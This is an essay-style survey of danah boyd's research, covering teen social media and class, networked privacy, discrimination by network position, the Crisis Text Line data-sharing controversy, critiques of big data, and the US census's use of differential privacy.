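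boyd also argues that the division between MySpace and Facebook was more than a change of fashion, since 70 million people in the United States were still visiting MySpace in 2009. The sites' origins explain more, because Facebook started at Harvard and reached teenagers who knew students at elite colleges, whereas MySpace spread through people in their twenties in cities and through fans of indie rock and hip hop. Adult fears also mattered. In a part of the 2007 essay that Jerz reproduces in a post of the same title, boyd reports that the division was cleanest where the panic about predators arrived before MySpace became popular. Teenagers in much of the Midwest learned of both sites at once and heard that MySpace was bad and Facebook was useful for college.

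Eszter Hargittai, who studies differences in internet use, had data on the question from a survey of 1,060 first-year students at the University of Illinois at Chicago, conducted in February and March 2007. She summarised the results in Crooked Timber's *Using Facebook vs MySpace* (2007). *Whose Space* (Abbott, 2007) reproduces the percentages, some of which appear below.

| Students | Used Facebook | Used MySpace |
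|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 60% | 73% |
| African American | 80% | 58% |
| White | 83% | 57% |
| Asian American | 84% | 39% |
| Parents had not finished high school | 64% | 73% |
| A parent had a graduate degree | 83% | 41% |

boyd wrote that the findings "lined up completely with what I was seeing on the ground". They do show a large difference by parents' education, and another between Hispanic students and everyone else. But Black and white students used the two sites at almost the same rates, so the survey does not support the division that Kat described. Many students must also have used both sites, which makes "flight" too strong a word for them. The sample came from one university and left out teenagers who did not go to college, so it may have missed part of the class divide. In the chapter itself, as quoted by The Society Pages, boyd was more careful, writing that the split was "not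 cleanly about race or class".

In Hargittai's 2009 results, published on Crooked Timber as *Popularity of Facebook and MySpace changes, but SES differences in use persist*, 36% of students used MySpace, down from 55% two years earlier, while Facebook use had risen from 79% to 87%. Hispanic students and those whose parents had less education were still more likely than others to use MySpace.

Institutions could turn this divide into unequal treatment. College admissions officers were stunned when boyd pointed out that recruiting on Facebook mainly reached white and Asian students. The US military banned MySpace but not Facebook. In WNYC Studios' *Gated Social Networks*, boyd explained that most officers had been to college and had friends on Facebook, while many soldiers had come straight from high school.

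This suggests that teenagers chose platforms partly for social reasons. Copying Facebook's plain layout might not have brought back MySpace users whose friends had left. But the technology also reinforced the division. boyd notes that users of one site could not message users of the other, whereas people with different email providers can write to each other. In the 2007 essay, as quoted in the Berkman Center's *danah boyd on American Class Divisions Though Facebook and MySpace*, she wrote that technology was "mirroring societal values". Her later phrase, "mirrors and magnifies", fits better because the lack of messaging between the sites turned a difference in taste into a barrier to communication.

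### Software and commercial power

An early critic, the British sociologist David Beer, argued in a 2008 reply to boyd and Ellison's article on social network sites that this work paid too little attention to software and the companies that own it. The article avoided the common term "social networking sites" because most users were keeping up with people they knew, not looking for new contacts. Beer thought the category of social network sites was too broad. As a student's summary, *Blog 10*, explains, it could include both YouTube and Facebook, although the two are very different. Such a broad category makes it easy to apply findings about friends' profiles to strangers' videos, where they may not hold.

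Beer also questioned the direction of the research and thought it should address capitalism, a point a reader takes up in the comments on another student post, *Post 10*. Researchers who look only at what users do can miss how the software sorts people and who makes money from it.

*It's Complicated* partly answers him on software. In the book's seventh chapter, *Literacy*, boyd (2014) describes Google as a for-profit company funded by advertising and warns that algorithms are not neutral, because engineers choose the data a system learns from and check its results against answers they consider right. But the chapter is mainly about what young people need to learn. One 13-year-old avoided Wikipedia and trusted whatever Google listed first because her teachers had recommended Google. The remedy boyd proposes is better education.

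In the introduction, boyd writes that she takes the "capitalist logic" behind social media for granted, and that it deserves criticism but falls outside the project. That limit is reasonable for a book about how teenagers understand their lives, but it weakens the argument about addiction. A site that sells advertising gains when users stay longer, so a study that sets this aside cannot show how much of the blame for Melanie's five hours belongs to strict parents and how much to MySpace.

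### Affordances and determinism

boyd uses affordances to avoid technological determinism, but her wording sometimes comes close to it. The 2010 chapter, in which she denies that affordances dictate behaviour, also has networked publics that "force everyday people to contend with" colliding contexts. Similarly, in the summary of her dissertation, boyd describes teenagers as "forced to contend" with the dynamics of these sites, though she adds that they reworked the technology for their own purposes.

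These statements are consistent if the technology forces people to face a problem but does not determine how they respond. The interviews support this. Hunter blocked relatives from some of his posts. A girl who loved the band One Direction discussed it with other fans on Twitter and kept Facebook mostly for school friends. In *Networked privacy*, boyd and Marwick go further and argue that sites like Facebook "have forced teens to alter their conceptions of privacy". This is a claim about how teenagers think, and it would need evidence that using the sites changed their ideas.

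Determinism is a greater risk in boyd's explanation of where affordances come from. In 2010 she traced them to the properties of bits, the units of digital information, which are easier to store, copy and search than physical objects. But companies also shape affordances, since they can delete messages after a day, leave out the share button or keep profiles out of search results. If the properties of bits were the whole explanation, every digital service would have much the same affordances and no company would be responsible for them. In the 2014 book, boyd more often treats persistence and wide sharing as things designers build in, so her account can include the companies that Beer wanted to discuss.

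Affordance claims can also be too vague to test. If Ruth and Carla's quarrel grows, one can say that persistence shaped it, and if it fades, that affordances do not dictate behaviour. A useful claim would predict, for example, that pupils return to old quarrels less often on a service that deletes posts after a day than on one that keeps them. A researcher could test this by counting how often pupils return to old quarrels on each service.

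## Privacy and discrimination through other people's data

A service that deletes posts after a day would protect a teenager from her own old posts, but not from what her friends write about her in the meantime. Ramón, a 17-year-old soccer player in North Carolina, hoped for a college scholarship and befriended university coaches on Facebook to show them his good character. His friend Matthew used the site for crude jokes and let friends of friends see his posts, because he assumed that everyone he knew used Facebook only with people their own age. He was horrified to learn that the coaches could see the jokes he had left on Ramón's pictures.

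Marwick and boyd tell this story in *Networked privacy* to explain why access controls, the settings that let a user choose who sees a post, so often fail. Both boys had chosen reasonably, but nobody can keep track of everything they needed to know. Matthew had to know whom each of his friends had befriended to predict who would read a joke, and Ramón had to guess what each of his friends might write.

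Sometimes the software is more clearly at fault. Taylor McCormick, a student at the University of Texas, had hidden much of his Facebook activity from his parents. When he joined the page of the campus Queer Chorus, Facebook announced it to his whole network, including his parents, because groups had their own privacy settings, which overrode his. Facebook's engineers could have fixed that. They could also have helped Matthew a little, for instance with a warning that adults outside his school would see his comment, but they could not have stopped a friend from being indiscreet.

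### Hiding in plain sight

Many teenagers gave up on privacy settings and hid the meaning of a post instead. Carmen, a 17-year-old in Massachusetts, wanted sympathy from her friends after a break-up, but her mother tended to overreact to sad song lyrics, and her habit of commenting on everything drove the friends away. So Carmen posted "Always look on the bright side of life". Her mother, who had grown up in Argentina and did not know the song, wrote that it was great to see her doing so well. Her friends had recently watched Monty Python's *Life of Brian* with her and knew that a man sings the line while he is being crucified, so they texted her at once.

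Marwick and boyd call this social steganography, after the old practice of hiding that a message exists, as with invisible ink. Only Carmen's friends could understand her post, though everyone could read it.

Teenagers also used the technique to bully. They wrote insults without naming the target, so that the victim and her classmates understood, but the writer could tell any adult who asked that it was about someone else. Hidden meaning protects a bully from a teacher just as it protects Carmen from her mother. The technique hides meaning only from readers who don't know the reference, and a current language model would recognise the lyric immediately.

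Mikalah, an 18-year-old ward of the state in Washington, DC, knew that government agencies looked at her Facebook page. She deactivated her account every time she logged off and reactivated it in the evening, when she thought officials would not be looking. Marwick and boyd say her method was unusual and encoding was common, but they give no counts for either. Marwick and boyd (2018) later argued that theories of privacy have relied too heavily on white, middle-class Americans. Mikalah's case shows what such theories miss, since few middle-class teenagers have a government agency reading their profiles.

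The seven teenagers in the more recent study *Teens, Privacy, and Algorithms* had to manage boundaries with software as well as with people, and they faced two problems that Carmen's trick would not have solved. They liked personalised feeds but felt violated when a feed showed them unwanted content. They also designed features that would give them more say over who could discover them.

### Secrecy, control and context

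Meixing, a 17-year-old in Tennessee, swapped Facebook and email passwords with her boyfriend and still said that she cared about privacy. She wanted to choose whom to trust. Her case does not fit the simplest view of privacy, which equates it with secrecy and holds that people give it up when they share something.

American law and most software treat privacy as each person's control over her own data. The law gives special protection to "personally identifiable information", such as a name or social security number. But Ramón's trouble came from Matthew's data, which Ramón had no right to control. The legal category also misses some data that can identify people. After AOL released search logs without names, reporters identified individual users from their searches.

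The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that information carries norms from the setting in which someone shares it, and that a breach occurs when it flows to a setting with different norms. A patient may gladly tell his doctor that he has HIV, but the doctor would breach his privacy by mentioning it to her wife over dinner.

Marwick and boyd object that this theory takes the context as given, although context collapse is common on sites like Facebook. They define networked privacy as an ongoing negotiation over contexts that shift and overlap. To achieve it, people need to understand, and have some influence over, the setting in which others will interpret their information.

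The objection is a good one for a Facebook page, but networked privacy, unlike Nissenbaum's theory, doesn't provide a test of which disclosures are wrong. It only explains why Ramón had so little power. Marwick and boyd say that shared norms may be the only real guarantee of privacy, but teenagers can share cruel norms.

Friends enforce norms on one another. Marwick once asked her students to break an unspoken rule by commenting on friends' old photographs, which pushed the pictures back into everyone's feed. Some of the students lost Facebook friends over it. A data broker has no such friendships to lose, and it can learn things about people that none of their friends meant to disclose.

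### Guessing from ten contacts

Suppose an insurer wants to know whether Ana smokes. She has never mentioned it online, but the insurer can see ten of her contacts and knows that five of them smoke. In this example, which uses invented numbers, 20% of the population smokes. Each contact of a smoker smokes with probability 0.6, and each contact of a non-smoker smokes with probability 0.2.

The insurer starts with odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. A contact who smokes is three times as likely if Ana smokes (0.6 ÷ 0.2), so each one multiplies the odds by 3. A contact who doesn't smoke is half as likely (0.4 ÷ 0.8), so each of those multiplies the odds by 0.5. Altogether:

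0.25 × 3⁵ × 0.5⁵ ≈ 1.90

Odds of 1.90 to 1 equal a probability of 1.90 ÷ 2.90, or about 65%. The insurer's estimate has more than tripled, although Ana disclosed only who she knows.

| Contacts who smoke, out of ten | Estimated chance that Ana smokes |
|---|---|
| 3 | 5% |
| 4 | 24% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 6 | 92% |

If the insurer had wrongly recorded one of the five friends as a non-smoker, one photograph of that friend with a cigarette would raise its estimate for Ana from 24% to 65%. Her privacy depends on a picture she may never see, so avoiding posting is not enough to protect it, as Marwick says in the summary of a talk.

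The calculation assumes that, once we know whether Ana smokes, her contacts' smoking habits are independent of one another, which is rarely true of real friends. Suppose the ten contacts are two families of five, and in each family either everyone smokes or no one does. The insurer then has two pieces of evidence instead of ten, and the estimate is only 27%, but an insurer that overlooked the family ties would still use 65%. Even when the assumption holds, 35 of every 100 people with Ana's pattern of contacts do not smoke, and they would pay the higher premium too.

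Most technical protections do little about this. Ana can lock her profile, but the evidence is on other people's profiles. Encryption hides what she writes to her friends, but the service carrying the messages can usually still see whom she writes to. Removing names from a dataset makes it harder to find Ana in it, but the insurer can learn the 0.6 and the 0.2 from records without names and apply them to her. Differential privacy adds noise so that published results barely depend on any one person's record. The insurer can still learn those two figures, because they describe a population.

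Hiding the connections works better. If the insurer could see only four contacts, two of them smokers, the estimate would fall to 36%, and if it could see no contacts, the estimate would return to 20%. But Ana's friends would have to hide their links to her too. A law could also forbid insurers to use contacts at all, which would cover even visible connections if someone checked that insurers complied.

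### Discrimination by connection

In "The Networked Nature of Algorithmic Discrimination" (2014), boyd, Karen Levy and Marwick applied this reasoning to decisions about things such as loans and jobs. *Fairness across Network Positions in Cyberbullying Detection Algorithms* (2019) reports their argument that society has to rethink its models of discrimination and look beyond individuals' fixed characteristics to their positions in networks. A person's position can hurt them even if it reveals no other trait. *Reducing Access Disparities in Networks using Edge Augmentation* (2022) credits the essay with this point and adds that well-placed people tend to gain even better connections.

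Google, for example, asked job candidates to list everyone they already knew at the company, according to *Networked Employment Discrimination* (Rosenblat, Kneese and boyd, 2014). The paper presumes that Google expected people with similar networks to fit in. A candidate who knows nobody there is at a disadvantage whatever her race or sex.

Someone disadvantaged because she knows nobody at Google would find it hard to sue. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, but not by personal connections. In *The Structuring Work of Algorithms*, boyd (2023) writes that anti-discrimination laws "have no conception of networks".

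US law already covers some discrimination based on a person's connections. The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids an employer to reject someone because of a known relationship with a disabled person. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral-looking test can also be unlawful if it falls much harder on a protected group without a good business reason. A test based on people's positions in a social network would often have that unequal effect. *Structural Group Unfairness* (2023) measured how well information could reach people in several real networks and found that women were worse placed than men to receive it.

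Such claims are hard to win in practice. Rosenblat and colleagues note that a plaintiff must tie her injury closely to a particular defendant's actions, but a hiring score may harm her through a proxy for race that nobody chose deliberately. They cite a survey of disability suits against employers, which found that plaintiffs won only 3%. The law is weakest for isolated people who belong to no protected group. Whether it should cover them is debatable, because employers may lawfully reject people for many arbitrary reasons, and people with few contacts have not faced the history of organised exclusion that led Congress to protect race.

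Computer scientists have taken up the essay's argument about law and society, using it to measure discrimination based on network position and, in some cases, to correct it. The 2019 cyberbullying paper treats network position as a sensitive attribute, like race, and audits a detector that relies on features of the social network. The concern is that such software works better for victims at the centre of a network than for those at the edge, who may have fewer friends to help them. Other researchers add links between people to spread information more evenly, or train models with fairness constraints, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes.

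### How much of this is new?

People judged one another by their associates long before ranking algorithms existed, so claiming that algorithms cause discrimination by association overstates their role. Employers hired their staff's friends, and lenders refused to lend in whole neighbourhoods. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 already regulated reports that investigators compiled by interviewing a person's neighbours and friends.

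Gangadharan and Niklas (2019) make a version of this criticism in *Decentering technology in discourse on discrimination*. They interviewed 30 people from European civil society groups and found that many "see through" technology to the older systems of oppression behind it, while more technically minded groups focused on the process and shied away from systematic injustice. They want both approaches. A group that only audits software may make a housing algorithm fairer without helping more people get housing.

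boyd is hard to convict on this charge. Rosenblat and colleagues wrote that the meeting of hiring and big data "has not produced inherently new challenges". In the 2023 essay boyd discusses software that assigns shifts to workers. Employers often buy versions that keep hours too short for benefits and too irregular for a second job, although the same kind of tool could give workers the shifts they prefer. She concludes that the problem is "not the algorithm, but the financial and political context" that makes such a design acceptable.

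Discrimination in advertising can reflect stereotypes that already exist in society, but a platform's delivery rules also affect who sees each advertisement. In 2019, US researchers placed job advertisements on Facebook, all aimed at the same audience. In extreme cases, Facebook showed supermarket cashier jobs to an audience that was 85% women, and taxi jobs to one that was 75% Black. The researchers had not asked for either result, so the skew arose in Facebook's delivery system. A different delivery rule could have shown more women the lumberjack jobs that were also in the study. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, calls such practices "digital redlining" and took a case about Facebook's job advertisements to the federal employment regulator in 2018. It points out that Facebook predicts who should see an advertisement partly from where users live and which groups they join.

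Software can also apply one prejudice to far more people than any manager could. *Discriminating Data* (Chun, 2021) describes technology companies as "amplifying and automating" the mistakes of a discriminatory past, which fits the evidence better than either extreme. People can still choose not to automate these mistakes. Evolv, a recruiting software company, found that employees who lived far from work were more likely to quit, but it left distance out of its hiring scores because it might count against poorer applicants.

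The 2023 essay also makes the bolder claim that algorithms can produce "a new form of discrimination" that does not fit existing categories. boyd gives no measured case of it, and it would be hard to notice because the people affected would not recognise one another. A researcher could look for it by testing whether a scoring system that many employers use rejects the same people everywhere, even after allowing for race, sex, age and qualifications.

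### Crisis Text Line

Crisis Text Line is an American charity whose volunteers counsel people in distress by text message. boyd joined its board at the start and chaired it for part of 2020. The charity exchanged 219 million messages between its launch in 2013 and early 2022 and claimed to hold the world's largest mental health dataset, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Suicide hotline shares data with own for-profit, raising ethics concerns*.

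On 28 January 2022 Politico reported that the charity had shared data from these conversations with Loris.ai, a for-profit company started by the charity's founder. Loris could use the data to develop customer support software. According to Silicon Republic's summary of the investigation, Loris had promised the charity some of its revenue, the charity owned part of Loris, and the two had the same chief executive for at least a year and a half. Tim Reierson, a volunteer, had raised concerns internally, and the charity had dismissed him in August 2021, according to *Crisis Text Line and the Silicon Valleyfication of Everything*.

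The charity answered that the data was "fully scrubbed and anonymized" and that Loris saw it only in a secure environment that the charity controlled. It ended the arrangement three days after the report, citing its "community's concerns" (Popular Science, *One of the biggest suicide prevention hotlines amends its data-sharing practices*).

That same day boyd (2022) gave her own account in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective*. The board had refused to sell data outright to insurers or anyone else. But counsellors kept saying that their training was useful at work and at home, and the founder proposed a company that would teach those skills to businesses. Some directors saw a possible source of income. boyd writes that she voted for the plan because fewer people might need a crisis line if more people learned to handle a crisis. The agreement copied the one for academic researchers, with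 limited access to scrubbed data. As chair, she had put staff grievances ahead of revising the contract, but no data had gone to Loris since the charity changed its leadership in 2020. She writes that she would have voted no if she had known what she knew by 2022.

Her account is candid, but she does not explain how the company she describes, which would train people in empathy, became the one Politico described, which made customer support software. Sharing data with a company in which one holds a stake also differs little from selling it.

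The critics objected mainly to the commercial use of the conversations, however well they were anonymised. EPIC (2022), a privacy organisation that had once called the charity a "model steward of personal data", said that no scrubbing technique or terms of service could make this use acceptable. It noted that in 2016 the charity's website had ruled out commercial use with the words "Never ever ever". WIRED's *The Real Harm of Crisis Text Line's Data Sharing* asked readers whether they would keep texting if they got a plain message, mid-conversation, saying that their words would help a for-profit subsidiary build a customer support tool.

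boyd did not defend the texters' consent as real. People who wrote in for the first time got an automatic reply with the privacy policy and a way to opt out, as DRK Foundation's *Crisis Text Line's Texts From Teens Build Real-Time Maps of Crisis* (2015) describes. "A ToS is not consent," boyd writes, meaning terms of service, and she knew that nobody in a crisis would read them. She argues that other duties can outweigh consent. The charity sends emergency services to a texter in imminent danger who has not agreed to it, and it uses old conversations to train counsellors and to decide whom to answer first when too many people write at once. She thinks it would be unethical not to.

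Those exceptions are reasonable because each serves people in crisis, and texters came for that kind of help. boyd's own work on privacy suggests why Loris was different. She told The Wall Street Journal that for teenagers in crisis the need for privacy usually "trumps all else". A girl who texts about her stepfather does so on the understanding that a counsellor is listening. Even with her name removed, her words have moved from that setting into product development. Under Nissenbaum's theory, the move would be wrong for much the same reason.

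Better consent forms would not solve the problem of networked privacy. The girl's messages are also about her stepfather, her mother and perhaps a friend who is hurting herself, and half the conversation belongs to the counsellor. The charity let texters delete their data with a codeword, but the friend would never know there was anything to delete. Marwick and boyd argued in 2014 that privacy requires some influence over the setting. If so, the people described in such a dataset need a collective say in how it is used. The charity could have given a panel of former texters and counsellors a veto over each new use, and published the panel's decisions.

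None of these accounts reports that anyone identified a texter from the Loris data. The more likely harm is that someone in distress reads about the arrangement and decides not to text. The charity could have checked for this by comparing the number of first-time texters before and after 28 January 2022, though news coverage might also have attracted people new to the service.

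## Data as something people make

Before anyone can analyse data, somebody has to choose what to record and which categories to use. The title of boyd's *Data Are Made, Not Found* (2026), a book about the US census, refers to this point. Crisis Text Line's dataset, for example, began when people at the charity decided to keep the conversations, remove details from them and treat the rest as evidence.

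This goes further than the familiar warning that data contain errors. The Census Bureau estimated from a follow-up survey that its 2020 count had missed a net 3.3% of Black residents and 5% of Hispanic residents. Those are errors, because the bureau's rules said to count these people. But a student might spend nine months of the year in Ithaca, New York, and three with her parents in Ohio. The bureau counts her in Ithaca. A census that counted her in Ohio would be just as accurate, and New York would have one resident fewer. A census taker can correct an error by going back to the house, but another visit can't settle which state should have her when seats in Congress are divided up, so someone has to decide.

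Data that people make aren't necessarily arbitrary. Once there is a rule for counting students, a count can follow it well or badly. boyd sometimes blurs this distinction. In *The State's Politics of "Fake Data"*, Liu and boyd (2026) compare a local government office in China with the US Census Bureau and find that officials routinely care more about what a figure does than about what it represents. In the blog post *Fake Data, Upcoming Book, and the Political Economy of AI*, boyd (2026) gives the paper's premise as "all data are fake, but some are useful". That slogan groups a number an official invents to protect himself with an estimate that statisticians produce by a published method, though anyone who relies on the numbers needs to tell the two apart.

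### Six provocations about big data

boyd had worked on the theme long before the census book. boyd and Crawford (2012), in *Critical Questions for Big Data*, wrote when researchers had just begun to download millions of social media posts at a time. They thought the size of these datasets mattered less than the ability to search and combine them, and less than the "mythology" that large datasets give a higher kind of knowledge. They offered six "provocations". Most are warnings about what can go wrong, so they are hard to refute, but some have aged better than others.

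boyd and Crawford first argue that big data changes what people count as knowledge. Chris Anderson, then editor of Wired, had written in 2008 that with enough data "the numbers speak for themselves" and nobody would need theories of human behaviour. boyd and Crawford answered that the tools researchers use shape the questions they ask. Old posts on Twitter and Facebook were hard to search, so researchers studied recent events such as an election or a television finale. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu from people's searches, soon became a stronger counterexample to Anderson's claim. Its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Anderson was partly right, though. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins very well without a theory of why they fold. Prediction without theory works better there because protein folding doesn't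 change from year to year the way people's searches do.

According to boyd and Crawford, claims to objectivity are misleading because someone has to clean the data and interpret the result. One analyst searched through enough statistics to find a close but coincidental match between butter production in Bangladesh and the American stock market. This warning has held up, and the well-known remedy is to test a pattern on data that wasn't used to find it.

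They also warned that bigger data are not always better. Twitter users do not represent people in general, and 40% of active users signed in only to read, so even a million tweets provide little information about them. The same problem affected surveys about Covid vaccines in spring 2021. One survey that recruited through Facebook got about 250,000 responses a week and overestimated the share of American adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points. A poll of about 1,000 more carefully chosen people came much closer.

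Data lose meaning when researchers take them out of context. boyd and Crawford point out that phone records may show that a worker spends more time with colleagues than with her husband, but this doesn't make the colleagues more important to her. They were right that hours alone don't measure importance, but a later study of Facebook data suggests that they were too pessimistic about what else such records could reveal. For married users, choosing the friend who knew people from many separate parts of the user's life identified the spouse about 60% of the time.

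The provocation about ethics is that data can be accessible without being fair to use. A Harvard group collected the Facebook profiles of 1,700 students without their knowledge and released them as anonymous data. Other researchers soon worked out how to identify parts of the set. The problem has grown since, because companies now train language models on posts whose writers never imagined this use.

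Finally, limited access creates a divide between researchers inside the companies and everyone else. In 2012 most academics could get between 1% and 10% of public tweets, and they could not tell how Twitter had picked them. Access got worse when Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle, the tool that outsiders had used to follow public posts on Facebook, in 2024. A European law now lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms, so governments can narrow this divide.

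### Who gets counted, and where

The raw answers to the US census are among the least accessible datasets, but boyd got unusually close to them. In *The 'Jenga Politics' Threatening the US Census* (Hendrix, 2026), she recalls telling the head of the Census Bureau that she wanted to study what makes data legitimate. He replied that the bureau had been working on that for 230 years, and let her attend any meeting she liked.

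She told Hendrix that most earlier censuses served kings who wanted to tax people or draft them into armies. The US Constitution used the count to divide seats in the House of Representatives among the states, which gave every state a reason to argue about the method. Congress has authority over the census and has delegated much of the detail to the Commerce Department, which runs the Census Bureau. Bolts' *How the Census Shapes Politics* gives examples of the choices officials face, such as whether to count prisoners at the prison or at their previous address. Counting them at the prison adds residents to a district where most of them cannot vote.

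Officials are making such choices for 2030 now. On 10 September 2026, the bureau published proposed rules on whom to count and where. In *Today's Census News is a Big Deal*, boyd (2026) writes that the White House wants the bureau to stop asking about race and ethnicity, which it says would protect privacy and make the census "colorblind". The count would also exclude some categories of non-citizens. People with two homes would be counted where they spend the winter, which boyd presumes is meant to add residents to warm states. The public could comment until 2 November (O'Neill, 2026). If the rules take effect, Florida's 2030 count could rise even if no one moves there and census takers make no mistakes.

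Somebody must also decide what to do about homes that never answer. The bureau sends letters and then a census taker. If nobody opens the door after repeated visits, the census taker may ask a neighbour, or the bureau may look for the household in other government records. For the few addresses still blank, software fills the gap using data from a nearby household that responded, a method statisticians call imputation.

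Imputed people can change how many seats a state has in Congress. In the 2000 census they made up about 0.4% of the population, but they were more common in North Carolina than in Utah, and the difference moved one House seat from Utah to North Carolina. Utah sued and lost in 2002, when the Supreme Court held that imputation, though a form of inference, satisfied the Constitution's requirement of an "actual enumeration". In *Differential Perspectives*, boyd and Sarathy (2022) note that the software doesn't technically need to produce whole individuals and could instead report that a house that didn't respond probably holds two or three people. It produces complete records because the law calls for a list of persons.

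Leaving these homes blank would also be a choice, and a worse one, because it would treat every home that didn't respond as empty. Here the claim that data are made helps defend the bureau, because it shifts the question from whether statisticians altered the data to whether they had good reasons for doing so.

### Time and money as pressure

The law sets 1 April as census day and gives the bureau until 31 December to deliver the state totals. Planners therefore add spare weeks in case something breaks, but Congress has often called this time waste. The bureau needs it to avoid a technical failure, yet asking for it makes the agency look inefficient, which reduces its support. boyd and a colleague who saw the same thing happen at NASA call this a "resource bind".

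In March 2020 the pandemic stopped the fieldwork, and the bureau planned to deliver the numbers in April 2021 instead. Only Congress could move the deadline. The Commerce Secretary assured staff that the White House supported an extension, but in July the White House announced that President Trump would veto one. That month he had also ordered officials to leave undocumented immigrants out of the totals used to share out House seats, and with a later deadline his successor might have received the numbers instead.

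The bureau shortened its schedule again. Its pandemic plan had allowed 182 days for processing the data, which involves removing duplicates, filling gaps and checking the results. After lawsuits delayed the end of fieldwork, 77 days were left. Managers thought they could finish in 84 if nothing went wrong. But Congress had held back money earlier in the decade, so staff had never fully tested the software, and it soon produced anomalies. Some civil servants talked of resigning rather than publish poor data. On 5 January 2021 the bureau's director, a political appointee, asked for incomplete figures. Staff reported him to the department's inspector general, and he left office later that month. The bureau delivered the totals in April, almost exactly as scheduled in the first pandemic plan.

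This sequence is the best support for the census book's argument because the dates are on the public record. boyd calls the wider pattern "Jenga politics", after the game in which players pull blocks from a tower and stack them on top. Politicians and interest groups remove support from an agency while adding to its duties, and no single change seems to threaten the agency as a whole. The publisher's description includes well-meaning data users among the players.

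The motives are harder to establish. boyd spent more than a thousand hours watching bureau meetings, and she saw the politicians mostly from the viewpoint of the people they were pressing. She doesn't claim to be neutral. *danah boyd, Data Are Made, Not Found* (Palfrey, 2026) quotes her as saying that she sees the civil servants "as heroes" and reports that she calls the book a "love letter". Palfrey recommends the book warmly, but he is an old colleague who chaired the 2008 task force on online safety that boyd helped to direct. Commerce Department officials could give other reasons for the veto threat, such as a belief that the law's deadline was binding, but they would have more trouble explaining a request for unfinished numbers.

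### What noise does to a count

In June 2026 the Commerce Department banned the method that the Census Bureau used to keep people's 2020 census answers confidential. The method is based on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much published figures can reveal about any one person.

It addresses the danger that someone could reconstruct individual records from published tables. Suppose the tables for a block of three residents give an average age of 40 and a median age of 36, and another table shows one person aged 70. The ages add up to 120, so the third resident is 14. In 2003, computer scientists proved that enough published figures will let an attacker rebuild the underlying records, and the bureau publishes billions of figures. Bureau scientists tried this on the 2010 census and reported that 46% of the records they rebuilt exactly matched a real person's block, sex, age,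 race and ethnicity. Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, researchers at the University of Minnesota, objected that many such matches would occur by chance, because someone who guesses a common age in a crowded block will often be right.

A program M satisfies differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person, and for any set of possible outputs S,

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S]

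The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy-loss budget. If it is 0, the published figures would be equally likely whatever any one person had answered, so they reveal nothing about anyone and are useless. As ε grows, the figures become more accurate and the protection weakens.

The simplest way to satisfy the definition is to add a random number to each count. For ε = 0.5, the number can come from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε = 2, whose curve has a sharp peak at zero. One person changes a count by at most 1, which shifts the curve by at most 1 and changes the probability of any published figure by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65.

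| | Block of 10 people | County of 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the noise | 2 people | 2 people |
| Noise as a share of the population | 20% | 0.002% |
| Range that contains the published figure 92% of the time | 5 to 15 | 99,995 to 100,005 |

The noise is the same size in both counts, so it hardly affects the county's but badly distorts the block's. Adding up 10,000 noisy block counts to get the county's population would typically give a total that is off by more than 200, because the errors only partly cancel. The county therefore needs its own noisy count.

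The bureau's 2020 program, called the TopDown Algorithm, took noisy measurements of the country, then of the states, and so on down to blocks. It drew the noise from a form of the bell curve instead of the Laplace distribution, which required a slightly looser definition of differential privacy. The bureau added no noise to state population totals, because they determine how many House seats each state gets. For the redistricting data, which states use to draw electoral districts, it announced a privacy-loss budget of 19.61, with 17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing.

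A budget of ε = 17.14 is very large, and makes the factor in the definition about 28 million. An expert witness in a lawsuit told reporters that the inventors of differential privacy would regard such a number as "pointless". But the factor describes the worst case, in which an attacker exploits every table at once, and the bureau divided the budget among many measurements. The actual protection may have been considerably better than the weak formal guarantee, though outsiders could not easily tell.

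The bureau also wanted files that looked like lists of people, so it could not publish a block with −2 residents. In the simple scheme above, an empty block gets a negative count half the time. If software changes the negative counts to zero and keeps the positive ones, empty blocks gain an average of one resident each. A county with 1,000 empty blocks would then gain about 1,000 people who don't exist, and if the county's total is fixed, the software must subtract the same number from its other blocks. The bureau's first test files had a bias of this kind, which made the counts for sparsely populated places too high.

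### Two ideas of a census number

boyd and Sarathy argue that the two sides in the resulting fight disagreed about what a census number is. Many users thought of it as a count, which the government had spoiled by adding noise. To the bureau's scientists it had always been an estimate. Since 1990 they had protected unusual households by swapping them with households in nearby areas. They kept the details secret, so nobody outside could correct for the distortion, and many users had no idea that it happened. In 2018 the bureau asked users which data they needed most, so that it could spend the budget sensibly. They answered that they needed all of it.

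The bureau ran the 2010 answers through the new system and released the results as a test. Users compared them with the published 2010 figures, which contained the old swaps, so some of the apparent damage from the new method could have come from the old one. Only people inside the bureau could see the unaltered file. boyd and Sarathy call the belief that published figures are the truth a "statistical illusion", and think the bureau broke it without offering anything to replace it. They base this on boyd's fieldwork, including 47 interviews on the subject, and they showed drafts to 54 people from different sides. Sarathy also contributed to an open-source project that builds differential privacy software, which critics of the method may consider relevant.

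At a meeting in December 2019, demographers and other users reported inaccuracies in the data for small areas and small population groups, and in comparisons over time. Such errors can carry over into other statistics. A death rate, for example, is deaths divided by population, so if the noise makes a county's population count too low, its death rate will look too high. A group of political scientists and statisticians found that a test version of the data would make it hard to draw districts of equal population, and that it tended to undercount racially mixed areas.

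Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues, who belong to that group, answered boyd and Sarathy directly in *The Essential Role of Policy Evaluation for the 2020 Census* (2023). They argue that researchers can evaluate a policy without perfectly accurate data to compare it with, and that swapping in 2010 left each block's total population unchanged. The published 2010 figures were therefore a fair benchmark for block totals, and the worry about whether districts had equal populations did not depend on an illusion of accuracy. boyd and Sarathy's point is stronger for race, since swapping could move a Black household's record into a white block and make the two blocks look more alike than they were.

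Explaining the dispute as a clash of beliefs also understates what the complaints achieved. The bureau reworked its software to reduce the bias and chose a larger privacy-loss budget than most people had expected, which made the final data more accurate. People who disagreed about what a census number is could still agree that a particular error was too big. boyd and Sarathy are better at explaining why this agreement brought so little trust.

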